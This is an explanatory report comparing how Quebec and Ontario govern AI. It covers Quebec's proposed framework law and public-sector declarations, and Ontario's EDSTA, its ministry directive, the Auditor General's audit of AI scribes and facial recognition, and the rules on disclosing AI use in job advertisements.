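### Speed and democratic control

The Conseil also expects an independent authority to adapt faster than a legislature. If a type of system became more capable and therefore more dangerous, the authority could move it to a higher risk level without waiting for a new statute.

Whether an employer may use software to infer workers' emotions is a political question as well as a technical one, and unelected officials would decide it. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy therefore propose public consultation on every draft regulation, periodic review of the authority's mandate, and a permanent forum for industry, regulators and civil society. The forum would be modelled on one in which 18 citizens and 9 experts advise Quebec's health and welfare commissioner. The governance experts went further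 and asked for periodic review by the legislature.

The Conseil offers the AMF as a model, but the AMF is under closer political control than the Conseil suggests, since the finance minister must approve its securities regulations. If the AI authority's regulations also needed a minister's approval, both the objection and the claim about speed would be weaker. It would be better for the legislature to list the banned uses and set the criteria for high risk, and for the authority to apply those criteria to new systems.

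The Confédération des syndicats nationaux (CSN), a large Quebec union federation, generally welcomed the report but demanded that workers and their unions be at the heart of the process, not just consulted. In a CSN statement, its president, Caroline Senneville, argued that unions also had to take part when the authority applied the law, because the essential decisions would be made then. This is a strong argument for workplace rules, because employees see how a scheduling or monitoring tool affects them before any regulator does. It is less persuasive for uses such as medical screening or policing, where patients and residents have as much at stake.

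The federation also wanted a right to a human decision like the one in the European GDPR, which would go further than section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector act.

### Declared projects and a shelved chatbot

The government responded to the report 24 days later with rules for its own use of AI. In the ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Le gouvernement du Québec en action pour une administration publique accessible* (2024), the minister, Éric Caire, required public bodies to declare every project or other initiative that aims to use AI. They must also carry out any recommendation or framework on AI that the ministry issues. The ministry has also adopted a statement of principles for them, covering matters such as reliability, transparency and staff competence. These rules apply only within the public administration.

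MCN presented the declarations as its response to the Conseil's call for a public register of AI systems in government, but in the announcement it did not commit to publishing them. If the declarations stay within the ministry, a welfare claimant cannot use them to check whether software assesses her file, as she could with a public register. She would have to ask the department or make an access-to-information request.

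The Conseil had also asked for a mandatory risk analysis of every AI system in the administration, including those that communicate with the public. Declaring a project is a much lighter requirement, because a ministry can declare a system without testing it.

By June 2026, 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 projects, according to L'Écho de Laval's *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire*. Jonathan Kelly, an assistant deputy minister at MCN, said the projects included image processing, planning, prediction and decision support. The total is evidence that public bodies are interested in AI, but it is a poor measure of risk, since a tool that sorts photographs counts as much as one that helps decide who receives a benefit. It also includes projects that may never go into use.

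The public never got to use a chatbot developed for Quebec.ca, the government's main website. In February 2024, Caire announced a test of a generative AI chatbot on the province's open-data portal, along with prototypes to automate billing and civil servants' insurance forms. L'Écho de Laval reported that an internal note from November 2024 described errors, delays and problems with the chatbot's fluency and handling of complex requests. Products on the market helped developers build generic chatbots quickly, but more specific ones took extra work. Kelly said the trial's error rate was too high for public use.

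The ministry stopped the chatbot because of its own testing, without a framework law. This suggests that careful testing can matter more than a disclosure rule, under which citizens would have learned that they were talking to a machine but not that its answers were often wrong. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the trial is weak evidence of what a chatbot could do now.

MCN has since turned to tools for its own staff. For example, a call-centre employee can ask an AI assistant for information while a citizen waits on the line. The Conseil's right to know might not cover that call, because the citizen is speaking to a person. A wrong answer could still come from the software, however. Kelly gave no date for a public version and said each ministry or agency would decide when its tools were ready.

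### The AMF's guideline for finance

Quebec's financial regulator, the AMF, published a draft guideline on AI in July 2025 for the insurers, financial cooperatives, trust companies and other deposit institutions it regulates. Under the draft, an institution would keep a central inventory of its AI systems, rate the risk of each one and make a member of senior management accountable for their use. It would also have to watch for bias and treat clients fairly.

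For example, an insurer that sets home premiums with a machine-learning model would have to rate that model and match its controls to the rating. If the model set higher premiums in some neighbourhoods, the insurer should be able to show that the difference reflected risk and not a proxy for ethnic origin. A program that sorts the company's internal mail could have far lighter controls.

The guideline would get its legal force from Quebec's financial statutes, which require sound management and commercial practices. A federal regulator supervises banks, and its own guideline on the risks of models, including AI, takes effect on 1 May 2027.

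The AMF's approach resembles the Conseil's proposal on a smaller scale: duties increase with risk, and a specialised body supervises compliance. It supports the view that Quebec can regulate AI sector by sector, at least where a strong regulator already knows the firms and inspects them regularly. A framework law would make the most difference for employers and landlords, whom nobody supervises as closely.

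### A new government in October 2026

The framework law had little political momentum in early 2026. Premier François Legault, whose government had commissioned the report, resigned on 15 April, and Christine Fréchette replaced him. The legislature was meanwhile reducing the number of public bodies (Arbour, Bélanger and colleagues, *Coups d'œil parlementaires*, 2026). Bill 7, adopted on 1 April, abolished several and merged others, including the health-care evaluation institute, which the Conseil had listed among the bodies that might help govern AI. In June the legislature passed Bill 11, mainly to lighten regulatory and administrative burdens. A new AI authority would have gone against this trend.

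The main parties entered the autumn election campaign with different views of AI's place in society and government (Hébert-Bernier, *Élections : quelle place pour l’IA au Québec?*, 2026). The Parti Québécois then took office under Paul St-Pierre Plamondon. On 21 October, the new premier appointed Anne Nguyen, the newly elected member for Prévost, as minister delegate for AI and digital affairs (CIME, *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères*, 2026). Nguyen had been AI director at the Conseil, which proposed the framework law, but her appointment does not commit the government to adopting it. Unpassed bills lapsed when the previous legislature dissolved for the election, so a framework law would need a new bill.

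The Parti Québécois had also promised a committee of experts on AI. Such a committee would be more useful if it settled the questions the Conseil left open: which body should be the authority, which uses count as high-risk, what obligations developers of foundation models have, and whether a minister must approve the regulations. Another broad consultation on principles would add little, since hundreds of people already debated them in 2023.

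## Ontario's rules for public bodies and employers

Ontario has had a statute on AI in its public sector since January 2025, but by September 2026 the cabinet had not made the regulations needed for the statute's AI sections to impose duties on public bodies. Ministries and provincial agencies follow a cabinet directive instead. Since January 2026, the province has also required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in job advertisements any use of AI to screen applicants.

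### How Bill 194 became law

The Ontario government introduced Bill 194 on 13 May 2024 under the title Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act. The law firm Dentons reported that the public could comment until 11 June. Second-reading debate ended on 22 October, and the minister responsible, Todd McCarthy, presented the bill to a committee on 14 November, according to a Legislative Assembly of Ontario transcript (2024). The committee studied it clause by clause a week later. The bill passed third reading and received royal assent on 25 November, according to Fasken's *Ontario’s Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent* (2024).

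One part of the bill enacted EDSTA, and the other amended the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA), which governs provincial institutions such as ministries, universities and hospitals. Since July 2025, FIPPA has generally required these institutions to assess privacy risks before they collect personal information and to report serious breaches to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), the province's privacy regulator. Those duties apply to an AI system only if it involves personal information.

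### What EDSTA can require

Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* closely follows the OECD definition of an AI system and lets the cabinet add other systems. The act can cover ministries, provincial agencies, hospitals, colleges, universities, municipalities, school boards and children's aid societies. It treats publicly available tools like custom software, so a city clerk who pastes a complaint into a free chatbot is using AI under the act.

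Sections 5 and 6 contain the main duties, and each one depends on a regulation.

| Subject | Duty in the statute | What a regulation must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Inform the public about the use of AI | What to publish, when and how |
| Accountability | Develop and implement an accountability framework | Its form and content, and who is responsible |
| Risk management | Take the steps that the regulation sets | The steps themselves |
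| Prohibited uses | Do not use AI in a prohibited way | Every prohibition |
| Human oversight | Have a person oversee the use of AI and provide information about it | What the person must do and explain |

A regulation must also name the bodies that each section covers and the circumstances in which its duties apply. The cabinet could, for example, start with hospitals that use AI to diagnose patients and leave out small-town libraries. Section 8 lets the minister set technical standards, but only for bodies that the minister names.

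The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought all four AI sections, 5 to 8, into force on 29 January 2025. The powers to make rules are therefore in force, but the duties those rules could impose are not. For example, a hospital that tells nobody about the AI in its emergency department does not breach section 5 or 6.

The government has used other parts of the act to make two regulations, which it filed on 23 March 2026 and which took effect on 1 July. According to the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page, O. Reg. 51/26 requires most public hospitals, as well as colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies, to assess their cyber security every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours. O. Reg. 52/26 requires school boards to give families written notice when they share a student's personal digital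 information with a third-party application. This requirement applies whether or not the application uses AI.

The law firm Hicks Morley (2026) noted in March that the government had issued no regulation on AI. There was still no sign of one in September, when an entry in the OECD's policy database, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), described the act's expected benefits as dependent on regulations being approved.

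Even with regulations, EDSTA would be hard to enforce. It contains no penalties, and under section 13, failure to comply does not affect the validity of a decision. If a benefits office used a prohibited AI system to refuse a claim, the claimant could not overturn the refusal on that ground alone and would need another, such as an unfair procedure. Under section 12, the act creates no private law duty of care, so a breach would not in itself support a negligence claim.

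### Should the principles be in the statute?

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) supported the aims of Bill 194 but objected to how much the bill left to regulations. The IPC's *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024) asked for a purpose clause requiring AI systems to be valid, reliable and safe, to protect privacy and to affirm human rights. The preamble already mentioned privacy and independent oversight, but the IPC pointed out that a preamble does not have the force of law. The IPC also wanted mandatory public consultation on regulations and whistleblower protection.

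Patricia Kosseim, the commissioner, told the committee that the statute should also ban some uses of AI. In *Standing Committee on Justice Policy of the Legislative Assembly Re Bill 194*, she argued that people would trust public institutions' use of AI only if those institutions answered to an independent body. She said the Ontario Human Rights Commission, the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Bar Association also wanted safeguards in the statute. The act as passed has no purpose clause, bans no specific use of AI and gives the IPC no role. It therefore lacks statutory principles and an independent authority, the two main elements of the framework law that the Conseil proposed for Quebec.

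The case for regulations is that AI changes faster than legislatures can amend statutes. The OECD entry describes EDSTA as a durable foundation that lets the government refine requirements as risks and technologies change, and it recommends phasing them in. The IPC itself called the reliance on regulations understandable in a rapidly changing environment. The argument is convincing for technical rules, because testing requirements written in 2024 for chatbots that answer questions might not suit AI agents that can change a person's file on their own.

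The argument for flexibility is much less convincing for basic principles and bans. A rule against scoring citizens on their behaviour does not need updating for each new model. Flexibility is also of little use until the government makes some rules. *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns* (Urosevic, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of research and technology, called EDSTA "no more than an empty shell". The cyber security regulation shows that the cabinet can use its powers under the act when it wants to.

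The clause that the IPC drafted on its own role would not have been enough to provide independent oversight. It would have confirmed the IPC's existing powers under privacy and access statutes, but it would not have helped much with, for example, a city chatbot that gives wrong answers about parking rules but handles no personal information.

### The directive for ministries and agencies

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* took effect on 1 December 2024. It binds ministries and provincial agencies when they use AI to develop or deliver a policy, program or service, or to make decisions about one. It covers purchased and publicly available tools as well as systems that the government builds. Ministries must manage the risks of each use in five steps:

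1. Document the problem and determine whether AI is justified.
2. Identify the risks.
3. Assess them and assign a risk level.
4. Apply controls in proportion to that level.
5. Monitor the system and update the assessment.

The Directive doesn't define the risk levels or ban any use. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes an approval process in which a ministry first completes a workbook on the proposed system. A steering committee on AI then reviews the risks and decides whether to endorse the project, and a council of technology executives gives final approval. Provincial agencies set up their own risk-based approval processes. In exceptional circumstances, a ministry or agency can ask the Management Board of Cabinet, the cabinet committee that issued the Directive, to exempt it from some or all of the rules.

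Ministries must report their AI uses and the associated risks each year to the ministry responsible for the Directive, and work with it to publish a list of uses. This goes further than Quebec, where the MCN collects declarations but has not committed to publishing them. Ministries and agencies must disclose when the public deals directly with an AI system or when AI is involved in a decision that directly affects someone, and must give people a way to ask about it.

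The disclosure requirement applies whenever AI is "involved", so a ministry cannot avoid it by having an official sign off on the result. Unlike Quebec's Law 25, the Directive gives people no right to an explanation of an individual decision. One of its principles calls for meaningful explanations, but the specific requirement is only to let people seek information about the use of AI. The Directive also states that this requirement creates no new way to have a decision reviewed.

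### A triage tool in a ministry, a hospital and a private firm

Suppose a ministry used AI to read requests for mental health care in a provincial support program and rank them by urgency, and staff contacted people in that order. The Directive would require the ministry to justify the tool, obtain approval and address risks such as the tool missing signs of distress in people who write poor English. The ministry would also have to tell applicants about the AI, because the ranking affects how soon they get help. FIPPA would generally require a privacy impact assessment.

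A public hospital could use the same program without following the Directive, which applies only to ministries and provincial agencies. EDSTA's AI rules could cover the hospital, but no regulation applies them to it. The hospital must still follow Ontario's health privacy statute, which the IPC enforces, and the province's Human Rights Code, which prohibits discrimination in services. It could also be liable for negligence if it relied unreasonably on a ranking and a patient was harmed. EDSTA's cyber security regulation would require most hospitals to report a critical attack that shut the program down, but EDSTA does not require them to report that the program has been ranking suicidal patients too low.

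Neither EDSTA nor the Directive would cover a private counselling firm that used the program for its own clients. The health privacy statute also covers health professionals in private practice, and the Human Rights Code applies to private services. If the firm ran the program for a ministry under contract, the ministry would have to apply the Directive to the program. For now, the hospital's legal position on AI is closer to the private firm's than to the ministry's.

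### Joint principles from two watchdogs

On 21 January 2026, the IPC and the Ontario Human Rights Commission issued guidance, *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that covers hospitals and other public bodies outside the Directive. It sets out six principles of equal importance: AI systems should be valid and reliable, safe, protective of privacy, supportive of human rights, transparent and accountable.

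The hospital would have to show that the triage program works reliably for different communities before using it on patients. It would also put someone in charge of pausing or withdrawing the program if it became unsafe. When a high-risk automated process could materially affect a person's well-being, the person should be able to choose a human decision-maker instead. For other automated processes, people should at least have a right to a review. The Directive includes neither right.

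The principles are not binding, but the IPC and the commission will use them to assess how organisations adopt AI. The law professor Teresa Scassa wrote that they fill a gap left by the province's delay in developing its AI rules. They fill it only partly, because the IPC still cannot order changes unless an existing privacy statute has been breached. It has used its powers on AI before, in a decision on biometric exam monitoring at McMaster University that, according to Urosevic, enforced its positions on vendor contracts and impact assessments.

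### What the Auditor General found

On 12 May 2026, the Auditor General, Shelley Spence, published an audit of the government's use of AI. It covered January to November 2025 and examined AI strategy, security, the choice of systems and staff training. Spence's office checked whether selected AI projects complied with the Directive and reviewed how a provincial agency chose AI note-taking software for doctors.

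Staff mostly used AI sites the government had not approved. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 public servants visited about 400 AI websites. A Microsoft security tool rated 244 of these sites at five or lower on a ten-point scale, and the audit treated those sites as unsafe or unsecured. The one generative AI site the government had approved, Microsoft Copilot Chat, accounted for about 6% of staff use of such sites. Of roughly 55,000 staff, 1,800 had completed the government's optional AI course.

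The ministry had no controls to stop staff from accidentally uploading personal information to these sites, and it did not monitor what they uploaded. The figures show a serious risk of leaks but not how many occurred. The ministry has since told the auditor that it blocked high-risk sites and that Copilot Chat had reached about 23,000 monthly users. Spence's office has not verified either claim.

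The audit also found weak testing of a facial recognition system that will verify people's identities for online government services. In 2022, the vendor tested it on 214 people and said in its report that the sample was too small. The auditor concluded that the ministry had not met the Directive's requirement for representative data. The published Directive calls for reliable and non-discriminatory AI but does not mention representative data, so officials who relied on that text alone could miss the requirement. The ministry responded that the rollout would include testing with diverse users and that people could still get services in person.

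The most troubling results were for AI scribes, which turn conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors after giving each the same two simulated recordings. Twelve vendors' systems recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine added information that was not in the recordings, such as a statement that there were no masses. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording.

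Two recordings are too few to estimate error rates in real clinics, and under the guidelines, doctors are supposed to check the notes. But the scoring made it easy for inaccurate systems to win approval. Accuracy counted for 4% of the points and a vendor's presence in Ontario for 30%. A vendor could have scored zero on accuracy, bias controls and system security and still passed. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejected the recommendation to give these criteria more weight.

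Spence also found that the government had not identified any prohibited uses of AI, although EDSTA allows regulations to ban them. The ministry had not decided who should track AI projects after approval. This is a significant gap because a system's performance can change when its data, users or underlying model change.

### AI disclosure in job advertisements

Ontario's rule for employers is narrower than EDSTA but already imposes a duty. Since 1 January 2026, the Employment Standards Act, 2000 has required employers that use AI to screen, assess or select applicants to say so in their public job advertisements. The Working for Workers Four Act, 2024 added this rule, which covers hospitals and municipalities as well as private firms, but not federally regulated employers such as banks. A hospital may therefore have to tell nursing applicants that it uses AI to screen them, but no AI-specific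 rule requires it to tell patients that it uses AI for triage.

The Government of Ontario's *Rules and Exemptions re Job Postings* (2024) exempts employers with fewer than 25 employees on the day they post the advertisement. A bakery with 24 employees can screen résumés with AI and say nothing. The regulation does not specify whether employees outside Ontario count towards the threshold. It also excludes:

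- general recruitment campaigns and help-wanted signs that do not advertise a specific position
- postings open only to the employer's existing staff
- jobs performed outside Ontario, or partly outside it if that work is not a continuation of work in the province

The regulation defines AI in nearly the same words as EDSTA. Using a language model to rank résumés therefore triggers disclosure, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Using a filter that rejects everyone without a particular licence probably does not, because the filter only applies a fixed rule.

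Other cases are less clear. An employer may advertise on a website that uses its own AI to rank applicants before the employer sees them. If the employer relies on that ranking, it is reasonable to say it uses AI to screen applicants, but the employer may not know how the website works. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI in hiring* noted that employers were still unsure about some details of the disclosure requirement.

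The advertisement only has to disclose that the employer uses AI. It does not have to explain what the software looks for, and rejected applicants have no right to reasons or a human review. A separate rule requires an employer to tell interviewed applicants, within 45 days of their last interview, whether it has made a hiring decision. But the regulation does not count preliminary screening as an interview, so someone rejected by software at that stage may never hear back.

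The labour ministry's employment standards officers can investigate complaints and order employers to comply. A court can fine a corporation up to $100,000 for a first offence under the act. Officers can easily check whether an advertisement discloses AI use, but it is harder to prove that an employer used AI without disclosing it. Employers must keep public job postings and the related application forms for three years, according to Mondaq, but that duty does not clearly extend to the scores or rankings the software produced.
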